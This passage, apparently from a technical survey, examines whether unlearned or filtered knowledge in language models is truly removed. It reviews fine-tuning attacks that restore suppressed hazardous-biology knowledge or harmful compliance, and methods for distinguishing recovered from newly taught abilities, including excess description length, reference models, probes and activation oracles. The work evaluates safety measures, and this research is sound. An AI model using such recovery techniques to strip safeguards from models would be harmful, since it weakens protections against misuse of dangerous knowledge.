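The separate comparison is more informative. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same unlearned model on different amounts of text from three sources, with each amount given as a share of the size of the forget set:

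| Amount of text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

A model trained further on a tenth of the forget set can have learned at most a tenth of the test texts directly. Even if it predicted those perfectly, it would have to be about 64% accurate on the other nine-tenths to average 67.28%. Most of the improvement was therefore on texts that it had not seen again.

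That still doesn't mean the model had retained those texts. Xu and colleagues class this case as "catastrophic" forgetting, in which a model also loses its performance on the retain set. At a slightly lower learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. A model in this state can barely process any text, which would explain why better prompts had no effect and why unrelated text helped so much. Fine-tuning may have repaired its general language ability, which is enough to predict much of a scientific abstract it was never trained on. Without a reference model, we can't tell how much of the 65.66% reflects what the model learned from the forget set.

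General damage can also make recovery fail. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the treatment in one setting, five times the highest rate at which they report nearly complete recovery in the same series. Retraining on the whole forget set then brought accuracy on it back to only 2.1%, and accuracy on the retain set stayed at 1.8%. The model resisted recovery because the treatment had ruined it, but a tester who looked only at the forget set might have mistaken the result for a success.

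Xu and colleagues produced more selective forgetting by changing only the weights that mattered most for the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, while accuracy on the retain set fell only from 65.5% to 55.9%. Fine-tuning on half of the retain set then raised accuracy on the forget set to 46.9%, recovering 22% of the loss. In a similar run, fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered 7%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is justified, because they didn't try training on any of the forget set, and a tenth of that set had been enough to reverse forgetting in their main experiments.

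The recovery share can mislead when a treatment has removed very little. In one run, unlearning lowered accuracy only from 78.9% to 77.6%, and retraining on the forget set raised it to 83.8%, which gives a recovery share of nearly 480%. The model had learned the texts better than it originally knew them, so a tester should always report all three accuracy scores along with the share.

### Models that never learned it

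If suppressed knowledge returns after ten texts, a model should take much longer to acquire knowledge it never had. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 300 million tokens. They are close to being reference models, since the filtering removed most of the relevant text before training.

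Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 3,000 books, but training on them takes only about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. One high-end AI chip can perform that many in less than a day. An attacker would probably find collecting that much relevant text harder than paying for the training.

Filtering has to happen before the main training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. A developer who later finds a gap in the filter would have to train the model again. The filtered models could still use hazardous information missing from their weights when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had fetched it.

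### Knowledge moved into removable parts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar result without starting from scratch. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they tested, has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and each token goes to eight experts per layer.

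REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. Further training on hazardous text updates only the new experts, while training on general text updates only the original ones and doesn't use the new ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts, which the developer then removes. The developer also applies a light round of RMU to what remains.

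On Qwen3.5, this lowered the hazardous-biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the experts back raised it to 80.8%, so they held much of what the stripped model lacked. In another of the three models, Jin and colleagues tested whether removing any experts would lower the score as much. Before the RMU step, removing the new experts lowered it from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

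Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. A version of Qwen3.5 treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, a recovery of 87%. The REX version rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, a recovery of 20%. But for the REX figure, they reattached the new experts before the fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts and can only fine-tune the model without them.

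Fine-tuning raised the stripped Qwen3.5 model's score to 63.0%, a recovery of 60%. That is almost exactly the 62.9% it scored after the experts were cut out but before the RMU step. The other two models recovered 65% and 49%. One of them also ended close to its score from removal alone, at 64.6% compared with 64.3%. In these two cases, fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU and left the effect of the removal in place. The third model ended well below its score from removal alone, so the pattern isn't general.

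All of this fine-tuning used harmless data. An attacker would more likely use hazardous biology data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their tests, but the reported results don't cover that case. The 250 million tokens used against REX are therefore not comparable to the 300 million used against the filtered models.

REX also reduces general ability somewhat. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because of lower scores in biology and health subjects, which are closely related to the removed knowledge. Jin and colleagues' main figure, a drop of less than three points, compares the model with and without the new experts, so it excludes the drop that the earlier training had already caused.

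### How much depends on the tester

A model can also appear to recover slowly because the tester fine-tuned it badly. The learning rate, the number of steps, the amount of data and the format of the examples all affect the result, and the best combination for one model may fail on another. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a set of standard tests that searches over such settings, trying 40 combinations for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack.

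TamperBench mostly measures whether a model will comply with harmful requests again, rather than whether removed knowledge returns. An automatic grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For all 21 models in the main comparison, at least one attack produced an average score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Five of these models had additional training meant to make their safeguards last.

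The clearest evidence that an attack's settings matter comes from tests of Booster, a defence that trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning will have less effect. Hossain and colleagues first used a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful training data. It brought an undefended Qwen3-8B to a score of 0.56. After they tuned Booster's settings against the attack, the defended model reached only 0.07. That result alone would have suggested an excellent defence, but under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

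Developers of defences often stop testing early. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Casper and colleagues found that such studies often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that even the best defences last only several hundred. The 10,000-step figure for the filtered models also comes from the team that built them. It is more believable than the figures for most defences, because fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge a model never acquired, but outside tests with other settings would still be worthwhile.

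A search for the most harmful score can also overstate how much harm a model could do. With no limit on lost ability, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to everything but may be too damaged to give useful help. Damage can also make a model look resistant to attack. A defence called TAR lowered the most harmful score of an eight-billion-weight Llama model by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended one.

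### What the cost of recovery measures

Enough training can teach almost any model almost anything, so it is useful to measure how much training a recovery takes. One measure is the smallest amount of data from a given source that restores a given share of the lost performance. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, restoring half of the lost accuracy took less than 10% of the forget set. With text from the retain set, it took between 30% and 60% of the forget set's size, and with unrelated text, slightly more than 60%.

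An experiment can only give an upper bound on how much training data is needed to restore an ability, because better settings might need less. If a small amount is enough, then anyone with the weights and that kind of data can restore the ability with no more data than the experiment used. If the experiment needed a large amount, the knowledge may be gone, but the tester may also have chosen poor settings or the treatment may have damaged the model.

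Further training suggests that a behaviour was absent only if the treated model needs about as much of it as a reference model. Suppose a treated model reaches some score after 10,000 tokens of hazardous text, and a reference model needs 10 million to reach the same score. An attacker who starts with the treated model then needs 99.9% less training data. If both need 10 million, the treated model offers no head start, even though its score eventually rises. The filtered models withstood training on 300 million tokens, while the RMU-treated Zephyr-7B recovered after training on ten texts, which suggests how wide the gap can be. The two experiments used different models and data, though, so the ratio between these figures would not be meaningful.

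A yes-or-no verdict depends on how much further training the tester does. Xu and colleagues' model recovered essentially none of its lost accuracy when trained on retain-set text amounting to 10% of the forget set, but 96% of it when trained on ten times as much. Someone who ran only the smaller test could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The stripped Qwen3.5 is also hard to label, because it recovered less than the model treated with RMU alone but still regained 60% of what it had lost.

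Plotting recovery against the amount of further training avoids the need for a label. Jin and colleagues scored their models at five points between zero and 250 million tokens, and Xu and colleagues' table gives three rough curves, one for each source of text. Testers should report the number of tokens and the amount of compute as well as the number of steps, so that their curves can be compared with other work. The filtered models' 10,000 steps averaged 30,000 tokens each, but 10,000 smaller steps could cover a tenth as much text. Testers should also report how many settings the search covered, and plot general ability alongside recovery so that readers can distinguish a model that has lost one ability from one that has lost most of its abilities.

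## Telling recovered abilities from newly taught ones

Enough training can teach almost any network almost anything, so recovery through fine-tuning may show only that the model can learn. This objection fails for the RMU model that recovered after training on ten texts, because the texts were about other subjects. In less clear cases, a tester needs to compare the content of the training data with the abilities the model shows afterwards.

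### Counting the bits that training supplies

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure both recovered and newly taught abilities in bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability $p$, its loss on that answer is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is 2 bits if the probability is one in four, and zero if the model is certain of the right answer.

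The tester goes through the $n$ training examples in order and records the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it. Adding these costs gives the total price of the answers while the model was still learning. The tester then subtracts what $n$ new answers of the same kind would cost the finished model. The remainder is the excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

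Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after the first $i-1$ examples, $\ell$ for the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, $\theta^*$ for the final weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the average loss on answers to questions outside the training set.

Donoway and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, and after each answer they both train their copies on it. The sum in the formula is the length of her whole message. The excess is the part of the message that has become general skill in the weights.

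Suppose the training set has 100 four-option questions and the model starts by guessing, so encoding the first answer takes 2 bits. In one case, training on a single item brings the loss down to 0.2 bits, or a probability of about 87% on the right option. Encoding all the answers then takes $2 + 99 \times 0.2 = 21.8$ bits. Encoding 100 new answers with the final model would take 20 bits, so the EDL is 1.8 bits. In another case, the loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.2 bits over all 100 items. The average is then 1.1 bits per answer and the total is 110 bits, so the EDL is 90 bits. The two models' scores would look the same before and after training.

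The knowledge needed for a hundred varied questions cannot fit into 1.8 bits, so the first model must have had most of it already. The single item showed the model which of its abilities to use, which Donoway and colleagues call elicitation. The 90 bits are evidence of what they call teaching, in which the training data supply the ability.

### Why one example can be enough

A question can be unclear about what kind of answer the user wants. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. A model that can add may still give the wrong kind of reply, and one example is enough to show which kind is wanted for every later sum. In the invented case above, using 2 bits once reduces the number of bits needed for each later question by 1.8.

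On average, a label can't supply more information about the underlying rule than its own entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode it. Donoway and colleagues go too far when they write that it can. A single surprising label can supply more. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules gives the answer "yes" to some question, seeing "yes" identifies that rule and supplies 10 bits. But that answer is rare, and the average for a yes-or-no label is still at most one bit. The case for elicitation doesn't depend on their claim, because a few bits are enough to choose between a few abilities.

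A low EDL alone doesn't show elicitation, because a model that has learned almost nothing also has one. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how EDL changes with the size of the training set. They represent teaching as a simplified task made up of many separate facts, where the loss on a question stays high until the model has seen the relevant fact. With 100 facts and the same drop in loss from 2 bits to 0.2, their formula gives the figures below. The elicitation column assumes, as before, that one example is enough.

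| Training examples | Elicitation: total bits | Elicitation: bits per example | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.018 | 48 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.0018 | 180 | 0.18 |

With ten examples, the total for teaching is lower than the total for elicitation, because the model has learned fewer than ten of the hundred facts. The bits per example fall from the start when the ability is latent, but when the model has to learn the facts, they rise at first and then fall, with a peak at about 1.8 examples per fact. A tester with only one training set can still compare the EDL with the improvement in the score, since a large improvement from very few bits points to elicitation.

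### Where the count misleads

Suppose a model usually answers in full sentences, so that its loss on a bare letter is 10 bits. After one example it answers with a letter, but its choice of letter is still a guess, and the loss stays at 2 bits. The EDL is then 8 bits, and the loss drops as suddenly as it does in elicitation, although the model has learned only the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that carries the answer. The tester should also check that the final score is better than chance.

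The EDL is an average over the kinds of question in the test, so it can hide a large change on a rare kind. If dangerous questions make up 1% of the test and training cuts the loss on them by 1.8 bits, the average falls by only 0.018 bits. An evaluator could easily overlook a change that small, even though it may be the only one that matters for safety. Using a test with only questions about the dangerous subject avoids this problem.

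The result also depends on how the tester trains the model. If a low learning rate made the first model's loss in the example fall steadily to 0.2 bits over 50 items, its EDL would be 45 bits instead of 1.8, even though the ability would be just as latent. A small EDL with a large improvement is therefore good evidence that the model already had the ability, while a large EDL may only reflect slow training. Training for too long can make the EDL misleadingly low, or even negative, because the final model can get worse on new questions.

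Donoway and colleagues also stress that the EDL measures prediction, not understanding. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) shows that better prediction does not always bring better performance. It reports on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct fine-tuned on as few as 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason in writing. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights got better at predicting such solutions, but their reasoning scores rose only slightly or fell. The reasoning scores of the version with 32 billion weights rose substantially.

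### Large gains from very little

That contrast is evidence that the large model already had the ability, because if 29 solutions had been enough to teach reasoning, the smaller models should have benefited too. But the experiment can't exclude the possibility that the large model simply learns faster from any data. It does rule out the explanation that the large model gained because training could change more weights, since the researchers got substantial gains from it while training only 0.03% as many weights as usual. That is still about ten million weights, so the small number of examples is a tighter limit on what the training could have taught.

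*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the trained weights much further. It compares full fine-tuning with training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained weights grew, across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

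A hundred weights can't store much. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that fine-tuning stores a couple of bits per trained weight in adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. At that rate, a hundred weights would hold about 200 bits, or 25 letters of ordinary computer text. The rate may be somewhat different for weights picked at random inside the model, but even ten times as much information would not hold a course in mathematics. Part of the recovered gap may be format, which takes few bits to learn, so "up to half" doesn't mean that half of the underlying skill was latent.

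*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude more information when the model had to learn the ability.

These results would be circular if the only sign of a latent ability were that it appeared after little training. The strongest experiment avoids this by creating the ability on purpose. Donoway and colleagues describe taking a task that a model had to be taught and first training the model on a related skill, such as multiplication written in a different notation. The same task then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers as a control,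 the EDL dropped to nearly zero. The experiments covered Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion. They didn't include models that had undergone unlearning, which may leave an ability needing more information to restore.

### Training without right answers

A more direct reply to the sceptic is to train a model without telling it which answers are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, receives a reward for some of them, and becomes more likely to give answers like those. The paper assigns the rewards at random, so they don't depend on whether an answer is right.

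Mao and colleagues used OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. They compared a copy from the end of the main training on web text with one saved shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to a smaller set of better, more task-focused data. On generated arithmetic problems, the earlier copy scored 2.5% and the later one 13.5%. They then trained both copies on the same written answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. On answers the later copy had written, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. On answers from the earlier copy, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. Because both copies received the same further training, the difference must come from what was already in their weights.

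The best runs were much more dramatic, with one taking the later copy from 13.5% to 80.0%. Picking the best of 16 runs by its test score adds only 4 bits of information, far too few to explain such a jump. But the best run is a poor guide to what usually happens. Mao and colleagues' own definition of what they call reachability uses the average:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big].$$

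This is the highest average score $J$ that any permitted training method $\mathcal{A}$ can reach from the starting weights $\theta_0$ with a budget $B$, where $U$ is the randomness in training.

In another experiment they also replaced each question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give a number. The copy they used started at 20.5% accuracy, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training data in the successful runs contained no real problems or right answers, so the model can't have learned arithmetic from it, and the ability was almost certainly latent.

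A failure with random rewards shows much less than a success. At an earlier stage of OLMo-2's training, rewards for correct answers helped but random rewards did little. A tester using only random rewards would have missed whatever ability the model had at that stage.

### Gains in a model that never saw the facts

Most fine-tuning tests supply right answers, which can leak some information about the test questions even when those questions are different. Feng and colleagues showed this with TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark of 200 invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. The model then did significantly better on questions it hadn't seen.

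Phi-1.5 can't have had suppressed knowledge of these authors. Feng and colleagues conclude that the benchmark contains patterns that carry over from one author to another. An author's birthplace may hint at the right name, for example, or the right options may share a style that the wrong ones lack. If an unlearned model had shown the same gain, a tester would probably have reported that its forgotten knowledge had come back.

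Like prefixes found by search, fine-tuning can restore a model's ability to choose a letter without restoring much else. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and tested them on the hazardous-biology questions. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when they counted the most probable letter as the model's answer, but not when they counted the option whose full text was most probable. The difference was greatest after NPO. They also compared training on multiple-choice questions with training on plain text, and recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who uses a different format may therefore overestimate how much training an attacker needs.

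### Shared sentence form

Training on harmless data may bring forgotten knowledge back because the data cover a related subject or because they have the same form as the forgotten text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They trained a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights to forget ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City…?" They trained it further on either other questions about the same ten authors or full-name questions about different authors.

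Training on full-name questions about different authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names than training on other questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the same-author questions recovered nothing, while the full-name questions restored names within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the unlearning, which had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the names that follow them. Training on the phrase with other authors restored both the phrase and the forgotten names.

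An earlier benchmark study had concluded that related subjects matter most. Yoon and colleagues point out that its related texts were often longer, so models trained on them for more steps. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, even *Lorem ipsum* filler text worked about as well as text about Harry. But the test scored answers by how many words they shared, in order, with the original model's answers, so a model that had regained only its usual phrasing would also score higher. The experiment with invented authors is more convincing because it required the exact full name.

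Sentence form therefore confounds any recovery test. A tester who chooses training data by subject may find no recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. Recovery after training on sentences of similar form can also be hard to interpret, because those sentences may have taught the answers.

### Giving a reference model the same training

Yoon and colleagues answered that question by repeating the training on a reference model, a copy trained without the ten forgotten authors. The reference model produced none of their names at any point in 47 steps, with either kind of data. The unlearned model recovered names after the same training, so the names must have come from its weights.

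The control was more necessary than Yoon and colleagues suggest. They say that neither dataset gives the answers to the test questions, but the one about the same authors includes sentences such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." Someone who had read that sentence could make a good guess at the name of the author born in Kuwait City. The reference model trained on such sentences still scored 0%, apparently because it didn't learn to get from a birthplace to a name. A reference model measures how much a model learns from the training data, which can't be judged just by reading the data.

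The same comparison would sort out most of the doubtful cases:

| Treated model | Reference model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Stays at its starting level | The treated model had kept the ability |
| Improves | Improves just as much and as fast | The training taught the ability or a shortcut |
| Improves with much less data | Improves slowly | The treated model had kept part of the ability |
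| Doesn't improve | Doesn't improve | The training was too weak to show anything |

Phi-1.5 in effect served as a reference model in Feng and colleagues' experiment, and it improved. A recovery test on the experiment's questions should therefore count only an unlearned model's gains beyond those of Phi-1.5.

The tester should compare the two models' final scores as well as their gains. Suppose a treated model refuses every question and scores 0%, while the reference model guesses and scores 25%. After the same training, both score 40%. The treated model has gained 40 points and the reference model only 15, but the extra 25 points come from the treated model starting to guess. The equal final scores give no evidence of leftover knowledge.

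A poorly matched reference model can also give misleading results. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. When they rewarded correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. If a tester had used the first copy as the reference for the second, the difference would have looked like hidden arithmetic ability, although some of it may reflect better general training. The reference model should therefore match the treated one in size and in all training apart from the forget set. An easier substitute is to invent facts of the same kind, which can't have been in the treated model's training data, and test whether it learns them more slowly than the facts it was meant to forget. This controls for how fast the model learns in general, but not for how well it can infer real facts from the rest of its training.

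### A sharp line or a matter of degree

A stranger's full name is an unusually clear case because a model either has some record of it or doesn't. The distinction may therefore be less sharp for other behaviours than the reference model's 0% and the gap of one or two orders of magnitude between the information needed for elicitation and for teaching suggest.

Even with single facts, though, models can recall some more reliably than others. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) studied the codes that a medical catalogue assigns to signs of disease, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 answers per term from a Llama model with eight billion weights and counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model on 800 terms and their codes, with 20 passes through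 the set.

The model learned the latent codes after 2.9 passes on average and the others after 11.4. Latent codes that it had got right in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 pass, and the rest of the latent codes took 3.4. Common codes are easier to learn, but after allowing for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the model still learned latent codes more than two and a half times as fast. By the end it had learned 98.4% of the latent codes and 69.7% of the others. The same training thus brought out some facts and taught many more, and learning speed distinguished the two groups much better than the final score did.

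The boundary between those groups is partly arbitrary. A code that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 samples, so the second group must include some facts that the model knew faintly. Skills are even harder to divide, because a model may have every component of a task and lack only practice in combining them. The S-shaped curve for the number of trained weights is smooth, with no point where elicitation stops and teaching begins. "Recovered" and "taught" are useful names for the two ends of a scale, but many real cases fall between them.

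### Whether the origin matters if the outcome is the same

Someone who worries only about what a modified model could do may not care how much of an ability was recovered and how much was newly taught. Working instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whether the model knew them beforehand or learned them during fine-tuning. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself as one of two common ways to bring out a model's abilities. If the purpose is to set an upper limit on risk, including abilities that came from the training only makes the estimate more cautious. On this view, the tester should train the model as well as an attacker could and report the result.

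The other side holds that the origin affects who can reach that outcome. According to *Bits That Count*, a model that knows how to do something dangerous but hasn't had the right prompt "poses a very different risk" from one that lacks the ability. A latent ability may come back after one example, or after harmless training by a customer who didn't mean to restore it. To teach a missing ability, an attacker has to find the dangerous material first, and someone who already has good material may gain little from putting it into a model. The remedy also differs, because a developer can try to remove a latent ability more thoroughly, but that won't help if the attacker's data supply the whole ability.

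Both sides can agree that it matters how much effort an attacker needs to get the ability. If an attacker can easily teach it to the model, whether the model already had it makes little difference to the danger from that attacker. It matters a great deal when the attacker has only a handful of examples, which are enough to recover a latent ability but not to teach a missing one. An evaluator who reports a high score after fine-tuning should therefore also report what data the training used and how a reference model scored after training on the same data.

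## Evidence from inside the model

Fine-tuning can always add something to a model, so its results need many controls. A tester who has the weights can instead leave them unchanged and look for the missing ability in the activations. Some methods only read the activations, while others alter them or the input vectors to see whether the behaviour returns.

All of these methods need a copy of the weights, or a developer who will run the test. Most need something else as well:

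| Method | What the tester does | What else the test needs | What success shows by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on activations | Labelled examples | The information is present |
| Layer decoding | Turns activations into words | Nothing, or a second model trained for the job | The activations point towards an answer |
| Steering, or removing a direction | Adds or removes one fixed pattern | Examples to find the pattern, sometimes the original model | The altered model can use the information |
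| Soft prompt | Optimises input vectors that match no real words | The text that the model should produce | Some input drives the model to that text |

### What a probe can find

At any one layer, the activations for a token form a vector $h$, which is a list of numbers. In a typical model with seven billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. The simplest probe multiplies each entry by a number of its own, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

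$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. To look for knowledge of biology, a tester could run the model on true and false statements and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true ones and close to 0 for the false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about which ones are true.

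Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued many kinds of information that probes could find in activations. But they urge care about what to conclude from the presence of that information.

One reason for care is that the model may not use what the probe finds. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove this with a short construction. Suppose the last layer computes its outputs as $Wh$, and $z$ is a non-zero vector for which $Wz = 0$. Then

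$$W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh.$$

If we add $z$ to a reference model's last activations whenever the input comes from the forget set, a probe can easily detect $z$ and so pick out the forget set, even though $z$ doesn't change any of the model's outputs.

A probe can also learn to do something that the model never learned. Yong and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times. They used seven unlearning methods to remove the aeroplane class from their main network, which sorted photographs into ten classes, and trained reference networks without any aeroplane pictures. They then froze each network and fitted a new last layer on correctly labelled pictures of all ten classes. This probe recognised 98.2% of the aeroplanes from the original network's activations, and 45.1% from a reference network's.

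The reference network had no knowledge of aeroplanes to recover, so the probe must have learned to recognise them from general visual features. It may also have memorised some pictures, since it was scored on the ones it had trained on. A tester who used the 10% expected from blind guessing as the baseline would have wrongly concluded that the reference network retained knowledge of aeroplanes.

### Whether internal traces predict recovery

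Yong and colleagues also compared the networks' activations directly. Individual entries don't correspond from one trained network to another, so they compared patterns of similarity. Let each row of $X$ hold one network's activations for a picture, and each row of $Y$ the other network's activations for the same picture. Then $XX^\top$ is a table of how similar the first network's activations are for every pair of pictures. The measure, called CKA, is the overlap between the two tables:

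$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}.$$

It is 1 when the patterns match and close to 0 when they have little in common.

Training involves chance, so even two reference networks differ. Yong and colleagues trained ten of them and found that pairs mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on aeroplane pictures. Another reference network, held back as a check, scored 0.80. The seven unlearned networks scored between 0.02 and 0.63, all below that range. Four of them scored lower than the original network's 0.58, so those treatments had moved the activations further from the reference.

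A low score doesn't show that knowledge remains, because damage also makes a network unlike the reference. The network with the lowest score classified only 28% of the other nine classes correctly. To find out whether internal differences had practical consequences, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned networks on five aeroplane pictures until they recognised at least 90% of new ones. They did this for four unlearning methods, called SSD, POUR-D, SCRUB and Amnesiac, all of which had brought accuracy on aeroplanes to about zero:

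| Network | CKA with reference | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | Training passes to reach 90% | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 runs) | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70% | 25–35 (3 of 3) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3) | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46% | 4–5 (3 of 3) | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 75% | Not reached (0 of 3) | – |

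The traces predicted recovery for SSD and POUR-D. Their probe scores were well above the reference network's, and they relearned aeroplanes sooner while keeping more of their other abilities. But Amnesiac had the highest probe score of the four and never recovered. SCRUB had almost the same probe score as the reference network and reached 90% fastest, though by then it got every other class wrong. It had probably begun to label nearly everything an aeroplane, which doesn't count as recovering the ability.

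Four methods are too few to establish a rule, and none of the networks was a language model. For large language models, Yong and colleagues suggest a reference that takes less compute to produce. If the unwanted data entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat just the fine-tuning without that data and compare the results.

### Turning activations into words

The simplest way to decode a middle layer is the logit lens. It applies the network's output layer to that layer's activations, as if the network had ended there, and gives a probability for every possible next token. If a treatment suppressed an answer only in the last few layers, the logit lens might still reveal it in earlier layers.

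In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to a version of Zephyr-7B that they had treated with a method related to RMU. The treatment had cut the model's hazardous-biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%. Decoding the last layer also gave 26.8%, and decoding earlier layers showed no sign of the knowledge either. But their experiments with altered activations showed that the model still had it.

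The logit lens can only show the next token. Newer tools use a second language model, trained to describe activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) found that these models can recover information that fine-tuning put into another model, even when the information isn't in the input. In one test, the model being examined gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The tester copies its activations into the second model and asks what the word is.

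Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured how far to trust the answers. In their oracles, the prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the oracle's own activation $r$ becomes

$$\tilde{r} = r + \|r\|\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where $h$ is the activation from the other model. Only the direction of $h$ carries over, at a length that the oracle can handle.

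The oracle and the examined model share their main weights, but only the examined model has the small adapter that encodes the secret word. If the oracle outputs that word more often than chance, the information must have come from the activations.

The four oracles named the right word in 17% to 65% of samples. Every oracle did better when the testers compared the probabilities of 20 candidate words instead of letting it write freely, and one more than doubled its accuracy. Testers need a list of candidates to use this method, and it always picks one of them, even if the model has no secret.

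An oracle's stated confidence did not help show whether its answer was right. One oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. When Torrielli and colleagues asked it the same question 20 times, the right answer appeared 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%, so agreement between repeated answers is a better guide.

The oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. For one model, it was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% with activations from halfway. A failure to find hidden knowledge may therefore mean only that the tester looked at the wrong layer.

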